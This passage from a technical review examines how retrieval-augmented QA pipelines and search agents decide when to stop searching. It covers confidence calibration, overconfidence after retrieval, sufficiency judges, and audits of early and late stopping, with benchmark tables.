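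These results are possible because a stopping rule uses only whether each probability exceeds 0.25. If an answer has a 20% chance of being right, a method that estimates 26% wrongly lets it pass, while a method that estimates 2% correctly blocks it, even though the second estimate is much further off. The Brier score, where lower is better, strongly favours the first method, whose error adds 0.0036 to the expected score against 0.0324 for the second. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proves more generally that the Brier score equals the expected loss from bad decisions averaged evenly over every possible threshold. A pipeline with a fixed threshold of 0.25 gains nothing from greater accuracy among probabilities around 0.8.

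The differences here are small enough that noise could explain some of them. Kieback and colleagues advise choosing a calibration method by how well the pipeline answers questions with it, and that advice is still sound.

### Whether retrieved text inflates confidence

Several recent experiments contradict an assumption behind all of these methods, that confidence responds sensibly to evidence. A passage that doesn't help should leave the model about as sure as before, and a passage that contradicts the answer should make it less sure.

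The clearest comes from Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, who ran Qwen2.5-3B without search, with a prompt telling it to search, and after reinforcement learning to search. They then took only the questions it got wrong in all three settings and averaged its stated confidence:

| Setting | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.879 | 0.859 |
| Prompted to search | 0.901 | 0.911 |
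| Trained to search | 0.948 | 0.967 |

Accuracy on these questions is zero in every row, so the increase in confidence is overconfidence. The model in the last row was also retrained, which could explain part of the increase. However, similar training with a tool that runs code lowered confidence in wrong answers on mathematics problems, from 0.968 to 0.868 on one set. Code returns a definite result or an error, whereas a search nearly always returns something that looks relevant.

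In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two 8-billion-parameter models a passage containing the right answer, either alone or with two unhelpful passages written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the added passages were irrelevant or merely on the same topic, the models' stated confidence rose and their calibration worsened. Calibration worsened most when the added passages supported a wrong answer, though confidence stayed about the same as with the correct passage alone. With ordinary search results, four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had average ECEs between 0.41 and 0.58.

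The effect also appears in measures other than stated confidence. In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) measured how much ten sampled answers to the same question differed, using a score that roughly counts the distinct meanings among them. For Mistral-7B on a set of questions about named entities, the score was 4.18 with no document, 1.08 with a document containing the answer, and 1.08 with an irrelevant one. Llama-2-7B's score fell from 4.25 with no document to 2.28 with an irrelevant one. Measures based on token probabilities also fell, though the irrelevant documents didn't improve accuracy.

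On two of the three datasets, when Llama's answer stayed the same after it read an irrelevant document, its uncertainty rose slightly. The overall fall in uncertainty must therefore come from questions where the document changed the answer. The models may have adopted wrong answers from the text or, much less worryingly, they may have kept answering that the document didn't contain the answer.

Evidence from stronger models is thinner. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2025; updated with runs from August 2026) found that web search raised GPT-5's accuracy from 75.5% to 90.7% but worsened its ECE from 0.10 to 0.17. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. Kale attributes this to overconfidence, but overconfidence alone can't explain an ECE of 0.17, since a model that is right 90.7% of the time and states 100% confidence on every answer has an ECE of only 0.093. The higher figure would require underconfidence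 on some answers, or a different set of questions for accuracy and ECE.

Some studies found the opposite effect. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added up to ten misleading passages per question and found that the models became steadily less certain, as measured by token probabilities. Their measure averages over the ten most uncertain tokens in a response, so it may reflect uncertainty during the reasoning more than uncertainty about the final answer. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025), ten unhelpful passages made calibration worse but spread the confidence scores out rather than raising them. Replacing one of the ten with a helpful passage made the model very well calibrated. *URAG* (2026) reports both effects. As the number of retrieved documents grew, one pipeline became less accurate and less certain, while another became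 more certain with little change in accuracy.

Differences in the type of text probably explain part of the disagreement. Passages that obviously conflict or contain nothing useful can lower a model's confidence, while a coherent passage on the right topic can make a wrong answer look well supported. The second case is more dangerous for a stopping rule. Per-round calibration corrects for the average effect of extra text on confidence, but it gives two answers with the same margin in the same round the same estimate, even if one comes from a misleading passage.

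Training can reduce the problem if the builder has access to the model's weights. Xuan and colleagues tested a reward that gives every right answer at least 1 point and every wrong answer at most 0, so a model can't score higher by answering wrongly with low confidence than by answering correctly. The penalty for a wrong answer grows with the square of the stated confidence. Rewards that accounted for calibration cut ECE by up to 68%, and this one kept accuracy competitive.

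### Substitutes when token probabilities are hidden

TASR applies to a narrow kind of pipeline. It needs short answers, because the first token of a long answer provides little information about the rest. It also requires one fixed ranking of paragraphs, whereas many pipelines write a new query each round. Kieback and colleagues tested it only where exact match could determine correctness, and they didn't compare it with a trained stopping model.

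The most restrictive requirement is access to token probabilities. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that commercial interfaces provide these less consistently than they used to, and that the newest releases in several model families rule out methods that depend on them. Half of TASR, the check for whether an answer repeats, still works on such models because it needs only text, but the builder would have to replace the floor.

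Stated confidence takes the least compute because it needs no extra calls, and it can work better than the 1–5 ratings suggest. In *BrowseConf*, Ou, Li and colleagues (2025) had gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1 state their confidence from 0 to 100 after long web searches. The numbers were far too high, with at most 53% of answers right when confidence was between 90 and 94. But accuracy was near zero when confidence was below 70 and more than double the average when it was above 95. Ou and colleagues used separate labelled questions to set a threshold, and had the model start again, up to ten times, whenever its confidence fell below it. This raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on a hard set of web questions from 33.8% to 52.1%, with 3.8 attempts on average, while a majority vote over ten attempts reached 47.5%. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly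 concludes that stated confidence is useful for ranking but needs recalibration before being used as a probability.

Another substitute is to sample several answers from the same evidence and use the share that agree as the measure of confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) puts the compute for k samples at k times that of a single answer, which can easily cancel out the savings from stopping early. For example, a pipeline that stops after three rounds but samples five answers in each generates 15 answers, while one that always runs five rounds with one answer per round generates five.

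Agreement also can't reveal an error that every sample shares. *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path* (Julka, 2026) gives the example of a question asking which pharaoh is honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an Egyptian monument. The right answer is Seti I, but the pipeline kept retrieving facts about Ramesses II, and all five samples named him. Across six sets of questions, all five samples agreed for 42% of the wrong answers from a knowledge-graph pipeline and 59% of those from a text pipeline. TASR's repetition check has a similar weakness when the next paragraph doesn't correct the mistake.

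In the Osireion case, the retrieved passages contradicted the answer, so comparing the two would have exposed the error. Julka tested a rule that accepts an answer only if the samples agree and both the passages and the graph support it. Of the answers that passed, 91.9% were right, compared with 69.7% of all answers. But only 7.7% of answers passed, so a pipeline that used this rule to stop would keep searching on more than 90% of questions.

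## Case-by-case audits of stopping decisions

An audit of stopping decisions uses recorded searches to check what the model could have answered at each point where it stopped or continued. Average accuracy does not show this. In *The RAT*, by von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters answered 30–33% of HotpotQA questions correctly with the same search engine. But when the search had missed a needed paragraph, Qwen3.5-9B declined to answer 46% of the time and Apertus-8B only 4%.

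### Wrong answers from insufficient evidence

Joren and colleagues had people label 115 difficult cases by the definition of sufficiency given earlier, under which the text must support some plausible answer. In 52 of them the context was insufficient, often because it covered the right person or place but lacked the fact in question. The models responded to those 52 as follows:

| Model (2024) | Right | Declined | Wrong | Share of given answers that were right |
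|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.1% | 61.5% | 15.4% | 60% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 7.7% | 73.1% | 19.2% | 29% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 9.6% | 55.8% | 34.6% | 22% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.6% | 53.8% | 36.5% | 21% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 9.6% | 50.0% | 40.4% | 19% |

All five models declined to answer at least half the time, but when they did answer, all except GPT-4o were usually wrong. Each case here accounts for about two percentage points, so small differences mean little. When the context was sufficient, the same models were still wrong 3–25% of the time.

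### How well models recognise sufficient evidence

Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human labels 93% of the time with one worked example in its prompt, and 87% without it. Of its eight errors with the example, four were insufficient contexts labeled sufficient and four were the reverse. This accuracy may not be enough for deciding when to stop a multi-round search, because slightly more than half of the test contexts were sufficient, and far fewer are early in such a search.

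Von Däniken and colleagues counted retrieval as successful only if it returned every paragraph that HotpotQA lists as relevant, which happened for 15–22% of questions. GPT-4o-mini, as the judge, recognised 77% of the successes and wrongly judged 17–19% of the failures sufficient. Because failures were much more common, only about half of its "sufficient" verdicts were right. With Gemini's error rates, about 75% of such verdicts would be right if a fifth of contexts were sufficient. Requiring every listed paragraph is a little harsh on the judge, since an unlisted paragraph can contain the same fact.

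*Can LLMs Judge Information Sufficiency?* (Martirosyan, 2025), a master's thesis, reports similar results for knowledge graphs. GPT-4o-mini ran the Think-on-Graph pipeline on about 1,500 GrailQA questions and judged after each hop whether the triples, together with its own knowledge, were enough to answer the question. Martirosyan then removed critical triples from the recorded searches and had the model judge again. Its F1 for these verdicts was about 0.65, roughly what always answering "sufficient" would score if half of the cases were sufficient. The model strongly tended to overestimate sufficiency, which often led to a wrong final answer. A Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned for the task reached 0.70, a modest gain, and was better at detecting insufficient evidence.

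All these studies treat sufficiency as a property of the text, or of the text plus what the judge already knows. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, instead define it by results. They give a model a question and a set of evidence, sample several answers, and measure the share that are correct. By this definition, the same evidence can be sufficient for one model but not for another. For three-hop MuSiQue questions, they showed each model zero to three of the supporting paragraphs and added distractors so that the model couldn't tell from the total how many were supporting.

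A judge can be calibrated on average without being useful for deciding when to stop, so Li, Shung and Stadie also measured how closely changes in its confidence followed changes in the success rate, on a scale where 1 is best. Without training, Kimi K2.6 scored 0.43 and Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.27. After training on the sampled success rates, they scored 0.63 and 0.72. Changes in a current model's confidence therefore give some indication of whether new evidence has helped, but without training they are a rather imprecise guide.

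### The Search-R1 audit

Luo (August 2026) audited a complete search agent one decision at a time. The agent, Search-R1, is a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that its developers trained by reinforcement learning to query a search engine. In this test it received three Wikipedia passages per search and could search up to four times. Before each search, Luo gave the question and the passages found so far to a probe that only answered the question. The probe's answers were never fed back into the search.

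In an exploratory run on 200 HotpotQA questions, the agent made 523 searches. For 143 of them (27.3%), spread across 70 questions, the probe already gave the right answer. The agent still finished with the right answer on 60 of those questions, so the extra searches only added time, but it finished with a wrong answer on the other ten. With perfect hindsight, a stopping rule could have raised exact match from 46.5% to 51.5%, or kept it level and avoided a quarter of the searches.

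The probe can give a right answer without sufficient evidence. It answered 18.5% of questions correctly before any search, so some of the "reachable" answers came from training or luck. Luo's test is still stricter than the one in *Search Wisely* (2025), which counts a search as unnecessary if the model gives an equivalent answer without it, even if both answers are wrong.

Luo then trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model as a judge to capture some of these savings. The judge used S2G-RAG's format, a sufficiency flag with a list of missing items. Its training data was 3,009 snapshots of searches on 900 other questions. The pipeline stopped the first time the judge's score for "sufficient" passed a threshold. Luo set the threshold on 100 validation questions, requiring at least ten "stop" verdicts and at least 90% of them to be right.

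The chosen threshold produced 11 "stop" verdicts on the validation questions, and ten were right, a precision of 0.91. On 800 new test questions, precision was 0.62. With only 11 verdicts, the 95% interval for the validation precision runs from about 62% to 98%, so the result was weak evidence that precision was above 90%. The threshold was also chosen because it met a precision target on this small sample, so its measured precision there was probably too high by chance. Reaching 0.90 on the test questions would have required a threshold so high that the judge caught only about one in 175 of the good stopping points.

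The judge's effect on the system was small:

| 800 test questions | Search-R1 alone | With the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 359 | 354 |
| Exact match | 44.9% | 44.3% |
| Searches | 2,081 | 2,004 |

Searches fell by 3.7%. Exact match fell by 0.6 points, with an interval from no loss to a loss of 1.25 points. Luo had decided beforehand to accept a loss of up to two points, so the judge passed. But it stopped early on only 69 questions, and 27 of those stops were unsafe. There were 294 questions with a good opportunity to stop, and the judge used it on 42. Saving 77 searches also required running the judge throughout the search process, and Luo didn't convert that computation into a cost.

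### How 27 unsafe stops cost only five answers

An unsafe stop lowers exact match only if the search would otherwise have ended with the right answer. Search-R1 gets more than half of these questions wrong even when it isn't stopped early. Six of the 27 unsafe stops turned a right answer into a wrong one. The other 21 made no difference to the score, mostly because the full search would have failed too. On one further question, the judge stopped the search at a right answer that the agent would later have lost, so the net loss was five right answers.

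The average also includes 731 questions on which the judge never stopped the search early. If all 27 unsafe stops had spoiled right answers, exact match would have fallen by more than three points, and the judge would have failed Luo's test with the same rate of unsafe stops. An unsafe stop is more likely to spoil a right answer when the agent is more accurate, because more of its searches would have ended correctly. A judge that looks harmless with a weak agent may therefore noticeably lower the accuracy of a strong one.

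The judge's stops were unsafe 39% of the time, but this was far better than chance. In the exploratory run, stopping before a randomly chosen search would have been unsafe about 73% of the time. The answers the judge accepted were also right more often than Search-R1's answers in general, 61% against 45%, because it tended to stop on easier questions. The fairest comparison is with the agent's accuracy on the same 69 questions without the judge, where the counts imply it would have got about 47 right, or 68%. The judge therefore lowered accuracy by about seven points on the questions where it stopped the search, and the 0.6-point figure averages that loss over all questions.

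### Why a judge that ranked better made the system worse

In an earlier diagnostic with 200 questions, Luo trained a judge on plain "sufficient" or "insufficient" labels. Its average precision, which is high when good stopping points score higher than bad ones, rose from 0.732 to 0.828. But when this judge controlled the search, exact match fell from 36.5% to 31.5%, and the average number of searches fell from 2.6 to 1.4.

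Average precision depends only on the order of the scores, but the stopping rule depends on where they fall relative to a threshold. Suppose the judge scores three rounds of a search 1, 2 and 5, and only the third has the right answer. The order is perfect, but with a threshold of zero, as in this diagnostic, the pipeline stops in round one, before reaching the third. A threshold of 4 would have fixed this example. The problem is worse in longer searches because each round adds another chance of a false stop.

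Training the judge to also list missing items cut its wrong "stop" verdicts from 99 to 24, and exact match recovered to 35.5%, with 2.4 searches per question. The list may help the judge notice gaps, but these figures are close to those for the agent running without intervention, and the advantage over an untrained judge using the same format was within the noise. In the 800-question test, the final judge again ranked stopping points better than its untrained version but gave less usable scores, with a calibration error of 0.29 against 0.12.

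Moving a judge to a different agent can be even riskier. Luo attached the published judge from SIM-RAG to Search-R1 on 200 questions, and it made eight answers worse and improved none.

### Agents that stop too early

Shao, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, audited 28,493 searches by agents based on Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4.1-mini labelled each step for whether the evidence was clear and sufficient, and its labels agreed fairly well with those of human experts (a kappa of 0.73). The table shows how often agents answered without ever having had good evidence, and how often they had it but never answered:

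| Agent | Answered without good evidence | Had good evidence but didn't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 63.1% | 3.0% |
| Given examples in the prompt | 51.1% | 2.4% |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 35.3% | 8.5% |

Reinforcement learning nearly halved the first error and almost tripled the second. The trade looks worthwhile, since the trained agents were right 31.6% of the time with good evidence and 8.4% without any support. (*DoGBench* (2026) cites the same benchmark for a rate of 76.5% among trained agents. The gap is too large for rounding, so the two figures probably come from different versions or ways of counting.)

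Much stronger agents can find the evidence and fail to read it. *Question's Gambit* (2026) traced 79 wrong answers by GPT-5.5. In only three cases, the search returned no document containing what the agent needed. In 53, it returned such a document but the agent never opened or cited it, and in 44 of those the agent didn't even preview it. In the remaining 23, the agent opened or cited the document and still answered wrongly. An audit that counts a document as found once it appears in the results would call most of these stops well supported, including the 53 in which the agent never opened the document.

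Early stopping is particularly damaging when someone else controls the order of the results. *CAVEAT* (2026) tested shopping agents in online stores that steer buyers towards certain products. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 times on the hardest tasks, and every time it had stopped on the first of 88 pages and bought an acceptable product that wasn't the best one. Agents often stated that they had searched enough in both successful and failed runs, so these statements were little use for telling the two apart. It is harder to judge when to stop looking for the best of many options than when to stop looking for a birthplace, because no single page can show that the search is complete.

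### Agents that search too long

The opposite fault is common on hard research questions. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, ran six open-weight agents on 830 questions over a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents, for which people had labelled the documents that matter:

| Agent | Accuracy | Median searches | Ended without an answer |
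|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.1 | 74.1% | 14 | 9.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 69.2% | 22 | 16.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 68.6% | 21 | 0.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 55.2% | 19 | 1.3% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 52.2% | 30 | 38.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38.0% | 33 | 12.8% |

After an agent had found its first document that was sufficient to derive the answer, 58–74% of its later searches added no new evidence. These searches wasted money, and Tongyi DeepResearch's accumulated search results also often filled its context window before it could answer.

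Runs that ended in a wrong answer were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones, but Liu, Mao and colleagues don't attribute most of the difference to the stopping decision. In 48–64% of the wrong runs, the agent never found a document with the answer, so it had good reason to keep searching but needed a better query. On questions where some agents found such a document and others didn't, those that did were right 73.8% of the time and the others 2.2%. A judge that ended failing searches sooner would reduce computation, but it would improve the answers only if the agent could also decline to answer.

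*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that searching made models more accurate on answerable questions but worse at declining unanswerable ones. The problem was worst in reasoning models and with noisy search results. For answerable questions, *HALT* (Roh and Han, 2026) stopped the search once the evidence supported every claim on a list of expected steps. This removed redundant searches on three multi-hop datasets while largely preserving exact match. Like FiSKE, which uses a checklist of clues, HALT depends on having the right list.

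An agent can also judge its evidence correctly and then ignore the judgment. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave seven agents HotpotQA questions and a search tool that sometimes returned paragraphs from unrelated questions. On a separate copy of the conversation, they asked each agent whether the latest result was useful. The agents called the faulty tool's results useless 97–100% of the time. But after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents answered at most 7% of questions and otherwise kept searching until they ran out of moves. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered one of 284 such questions on its own. When forced to answer at that point, it got 114 right, mostly from memory.

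Better instructions didn't solve this. When told how many moves they had, the smaller models waited until the last one, and with twice as many moves they made about twice as many calls for no gain. Writing the stopping rule into the prompt worked only partly, and the three smallest models didn't use a running count of useless results to decide when to stop. But software that forced an answer after five useless results raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from 50.1% to 59.8%, averaged over six patterns of tool failure. Claude Sonnet 5, the only agent that partly based its stopping on the evidence without being told to, went from 63.2% to 65.3% on 100 questions, which could be chance.

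The forced rule worked about as well when a simple count of shared words replaced the agent's judgment of each result. A word count can easily replace that judgment when the faulty results come from unrelated questions. When the faulty results stayed on topic, the agents judged them less accurately but still seldom acted on their judgments. The limit of five also suited this test, in which the tool recovered after at most three failures or not at all. Zhang and colleagues found that when the tool recovered more slowly, the rule could make the agent give up just before the tool started working again.

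## Whole-pipeline comparisons of accuracy and cost

How often a judge agrees with people about relevance doesn't determine whether it saves a pipeline time, because even an accurate judge may take more time to run than it saves. The most direct test is to change only the judge, keeping the search engine and answering model the same, and compare the final answers and the number of rounds. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 come close to this, mostly with answering models of about 8 billion parameters.

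### The value of another round

Most stopping judges assess only whether the current evidence is sufficient or the current draft is right. If not, the pipeline searches again, even when another search is unlikely to help. Stop-RAG, which Park and colleagues published in October 2025, instead compares the predicted score from answering now with the predicted score from continuing.

To train the controller that makes these predictions, they ran each training question through all ten rounds without stopping. At each point, the answering model, Llama-3.1-8B, wrote eight final answers from the evidence so far, and they averaged the F1 scores. In their simplest form, the targets are:

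value of stopping after round t = average F1 of the answers after round t

value of continuing after round t = highest average F1 after any later round

Here is how that works for the *La La Land* question, with a limit of three rounds and invented scores:

| Round | New evidence | Value of stopping | Value of continuing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The film's article | 0.10 | 0.85 | Continue |
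| 2 | Chazelle's biography | 0.85 | 0.70 | Stop |
| 3 | An article on another director | 0.70 | None (limit reached) | Answer |

After round one, the value of continuing is 0.85, the higher of the two later scores. After round two, the only later score is 0.70, so another search would lower the score by 0.15. A good sufficiency judge would also stop after round two. The two approaches differ when the evidence is poor and further searches make it worse. If the three scores were 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, a sufficiency judge would keep searching, while Stop-RAG's targets favour answering after round one.

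The full method also uses the controller's own predictions. In this example, the target for continuing after round one becomes:

target = (1 − λ) × (the higher of the controller's two predictions for round two) + λ × 0.85

If the controller currently predicts 0.60 for stopping after round two and 0.65 for continuing, and λ is 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.75. Training starts with λ at 1, which uses only the measured scores, and gradually lowers it to 0.1. A measured score comes from a single recorded search, so it depends partly on luck. The controller's predictions draw on many searches and vary less, but they are uninformative early in training. With more rounds remaining, the method blends predictions from one round ahead, two rounds ahead and so on.

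The controller is a small language model, DeBERTa-v3-large, that reads the question and the retrieved documents. It stops the search when the value of stopping exceeds the value of continuing by a margin, which Park and colleagues tuned on 1,000 validation questions. Some adjustment is probably necessary because the training targets overstate the value of continuing. They use the highest score from any later round, which assumes that the controller would always stop at the best one.

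They also discarded training examples in which the answers scored zero at that point and in every later round. These examples don't show which choice is better, but without them, the controller never learns to stop a search that won't succeed.

### Better timing for the same number of rounds

Park and colleagues compared the controller with two alternatives in the same pipeline. One always ran ten rounds. In the other, Llama-3.1-8B made the stopping decision itself. Each dataset had 1,000 test questions:

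| Who decides | MuSiQue: EM | MuSiQue: rounds | HotpotQA: EM | 2WikiMultihopQA: EM | 2WikiMultihopQA: rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (always ten rounds) | 34.5% | 10.0 | 51.0% | 64.9% | 10.0 |
| The answering model | 34.2% | 7.6 | 51.4% | 64.9% | 5.0 |
| The trained controller | 36.8% | 8.6 | 52.4% | 68.2% | 5.1 |

On 2WikiMultihopQA, self-stopping halved the number of rounds with no loss of accuracy. The trained controller scored 3.3 points higher with almost the same number of rounds, so the answering model's stopping decisions were worse than the controller's. On MuSiQue, some of the controller's advantage may come from running an extra round per question. The one-point gain on HotpotQA could easily be due to chance.

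The table lacks a row for always running five rounds, so we can't tell whether self-stopping on 2WikiMultihopQA beat a rule that needs no judge. Fixed budgets can be hard to beat. TASR, for example, did significantly better than three fixed rounds in only seven of 32 tests.

The controller's score depended on the form of its training targets. On MuSiQue, a controller trained on a yes/no label for whether stopping was better scored 33.3%, worse than always running ten rounds. Three versions trained on the values themselves scored between 36.0% and 36.8%. This may be because a yes/no label gives the same weight to a mistake that lowers F1 by 0.01 as to one that lowers it by 0.8.

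Results were weaker on CoRAG, a pipeline whose developers had fine-tuned its model to retrieve step by step. The controller raised exact match from 30.9% to 31.5% on MuSiQue and from 65.3% to 65.7% on 2WikiMultihopQA, but lowered it from 55.0% to 54.7% on HotpotQA. Self-stopping scored within 0.2 points of ten fixed rounds on all three datasets. Park and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had made CoRAG's model better at ignoring distracting text, so a stopping judge had less room to improve accuracy. They don't report how many rounds either judge saved on CoRAG. If they are right, good stopping will improve accuracy less as answering models get better at ignoring irrelevant text, and its main benefit will become saving money.

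### Trained judges against untrained ones

SIM-RAG's judge, called a critic, is a version of Flan-T5 with either 783 million or 2.85 billion parameters. It reads the question, the evidence, the draft answer and the answering model's rationale, then accepts or rejects the draft. In 2025, Yang and colleagues tested it with GPT-4 as the answering model, on TriviaQA, a set of single-hop questions, and on two multi-hop sets:

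| Exact match with GPT-4 | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search, no critic | 60.3% | 35.7% | 28.7% |
| SIM-RAG, smaller critic | 77.3% | 37.0% | 44.5% |
| SIM-RAG, larger critic | 77.5% | 39.8% | 46.1% |

These gains reflect the whole pipeline, not just the critic. Yang and colleagues also replaced the smaller critic with GPT-4 itself, which is a better test of the judging. On TriviaQA, GPT-4 did about as well as the trained critic, so training the critic can't explain much of the 17-point gain there. On the multi-hop datasets, GPT-4 judging its own drafts did substantially worse than the small critic. Yang and colleagues suspect that it accepted too many wrong drafts, which is a bigger problem on hard questions.

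When other researchers fine-tuned the small critic's 783-million-parameter base model to answer HotpotQA questions directly, it got only 14.7% right. Its success as a critic supports the argument that checking an answer can be easier than finding one. However, the critic was trained on labelled drafts from this pipeline, while GPT-4 had only a prompt, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of an outside judge from the benefit of training.

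The trained critic also achieved only a little over a third of the gain possible with a perfect critic. On 500 HotpotQA questions, apparently with Llama-3-8B answering, the pipeline reached about 30% exact match in up to six rounds, compared with 20% without searching. A perfect critic that accepted every right draft and no wrong ones would have reached 47.2%.

Ren, Luo and colleagues (November 2026) tested a trained judge against several fixed budgets in *TRIO*. Their pipeline uses three copies of Llama-3.1-8B, trained separately to write queries, judge the evidence and answer, so it is still self-judging. To produce labels for the judge, they sampled 16 answers from the answering model for each snapshot of evidence. They labelled the snapshot sufficient if all 16 were right and insufficient if all 16 were wrong, and discarded the 11% of snapshots with mixed results.

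The table shows exact match on MuSiQue and Bamboogle, two multi-hop datasets that provided no training questions:

| Stopping method | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|
| Always one round | 15.6% | 44.8% |
| Always three rounds | 15.9% | 45.6% |
| Always five rounds | 15.3% | 45.6% |
| Untrained judge | 15.9% | 44.8% |
| Trained judge, up to three rounds | 18.6% | 49.6% |

As in the Stop-RAG test, the untrained judge only matched a fixed budget, and the trained one did better. The Bamboogle scores are all multiples of 0.8 points, which implies 125 questions, so the trained judge's gain over three fixed rounds was only five more correct answers. On MuSiQue, accuracy barely changed with the fixed budget but rose when the judge could choose when to stop, which implies that extra rounds corrected some answers and made nearly as many others wrong.

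On HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, which provided training questions, the trained and untrained judges scored within a point of each other. Training therefore helped only on unfamiliar datasets, which is odd, and the result needs repeating. Training the answering model mattered much more. When Ren and colleagues replaced the trained answering model with the original Llama, exact match fell by 6 to 22 points, compared with at most 5 points when they replaced the trained judge.

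A trained stop signal can also reduce accuracy. Yang, Zhu and Zhu (2024), in *CuriousLLM*, fine-tuned Mistral-7B to explore a graph of linked passages by asking follow-up questions, and to output "NA" when it needed no more information. Ending the search at "NA" reduced running time but lowered accuracy on all four datasets, by 1.6 to 3.4 points. This may be partly because the "NA" examples in the training data were questions that a single passage could answer, so the model had little training in recognising when several passages together were sufficient.

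### Deciding whether to search at all

A pipeline can also choose how much to search before the first search. In *Adaptive-RAG*, Jeong, Baek and colleagues (2024) trained a small classifier to predict whether the model can answer a question from memory, needs one search, or needs several rounds. To label the training questions, they tried all three methods on each one and chose the simplest that got it right. If all three failed, they labelled questions from single-hop datasets "one search" and those from multi-hop datasets "several rounds".

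This judge takes one small call per question, but it receives no retrieved passages, so it can't respond when a search fails. Some of its training labels also depend only on which dataset a question came from. The classifier may therefore learn to recognise a dataset's style of question instead of how difficult a question is, which would be little use on a company's own questions.

*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Marina and colleagues, 2025) compared 35 methods of deciding when to search, all with Llama-3.1-8B. Eight were published systems, including Adaptive-RAG, and the other 27 were general measures of uncertainty. With the uncertainty measures, the model first answers from memory, and a classifier trained on the uncertainty scores decides whether to search once and answer again. One of the simplest measures, mean entropy, averages how widely the model spreads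 its probability over possible next tokens.

They tested 500 questions from each of six datasets and counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer. The table averages some of their published figures over the three single-hop and three multi-hop datasets:

| Method | Single-hop: accuracy | Single-hop: model calls | Multi-hop: accuracy | Multi-hop: model calls | Multi-hop: searches |
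|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never search | 41.9% | 1.0 | 23.7% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always search once | 47.3% | 1.0 | 29.5% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Mean entropy | 48.7% | 1.7 | 29.6% | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Adaptive-RAG | 47.0% | 1.8 | 33.6% | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| IRCoT | 45.1% | 2.7 | 34.3% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| DRAGIN | 48.1% | 4.3 | 34.0% | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Rowen Hybrid | 44.9% | 54.2 | 30.0% | 67.3 | 8.3 |
| Perfect decision | 56.8% | 1.6 | 37.5% | 1.8 | 0.8 |

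IRCoT is the closest to plain self-judging. The model alternates between writing a step of reasoning and searching, and stops once its reasoning reaches an answer. On single-hop questions, it was less accurate than a single search and used nearly three times as many model calls. On multi-hop questions, it gained almost five points over a single search with about four times as many calls. Adaptive-RAG avoided most of the unnecessary calls on easy questions and nearly matched IRCoT's accuracy on hard ones. It did worse with the older FLAN-T5 models, scoring 47.6% exact match on 2WikiMultihopQA against 57.6% for IRCoT, in figures that Park and colleagues collected.

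Mean entropy worked well on single-hop questions, where it skipped about 30% of the searches and was slightly more accurate than always searching. On multi-hop questions, it triggered a search 97% of the time, so the pipeline did almost the same thing as always searching once, with twice the model calls. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that uncertainty measures perform comparably to the published systems on multi-hop questions, but in these averages mean entropy is four to five points behind the best three. Some of the other measures also require more computation than the published call counts show, because they compare several sampled answers, which appear to be counted as one call.

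Elaborate judges don't always improve accuracy. Rowen Hybrid checks whether answers agree across English and Chinese and across different models. This takes more than 50 calls per question, but it was less accurate than a single search on the single-hop datasets.

A good pipeline score is also weak evidence that the judge is good. DRAGIN, like FLARE, searches when the model's token probabilities are low, and it was among the most accurate methods on both kinds of question. But its signal was close to useless for predicting whether the model could answer without searching, with an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.58 across the six datasets, compared with 0.62 to 0.74 for mean entropy. DRAGIN also rewrites its queries using the model's attention weights, which may account for much of its accuracy.

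The last row of the table assumes a perfect choice between the answer from memory and the answer after searching. This ideal beats every working method, including those that search several times, while averaging less than one search per question. It has an unfair advantage because it gets two attempts at each question and always keeps a right answer if there is one. Even so, the result means that Llama-3.1-8B often answered correctly from memory but incorrectly after reading the search results.

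### Whether filtering out irrelevant facts pays

The strongest evidence against the idea that a judge improves answers by removing irrelevant text comes from knowledge graphs. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (Canedo, September 2026) reports 30,841 trials on six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each of the 125 questions came with a database query that leads to the answer, so Canedo knew exactly which triples the model needed, which the paper calls the "answer path".

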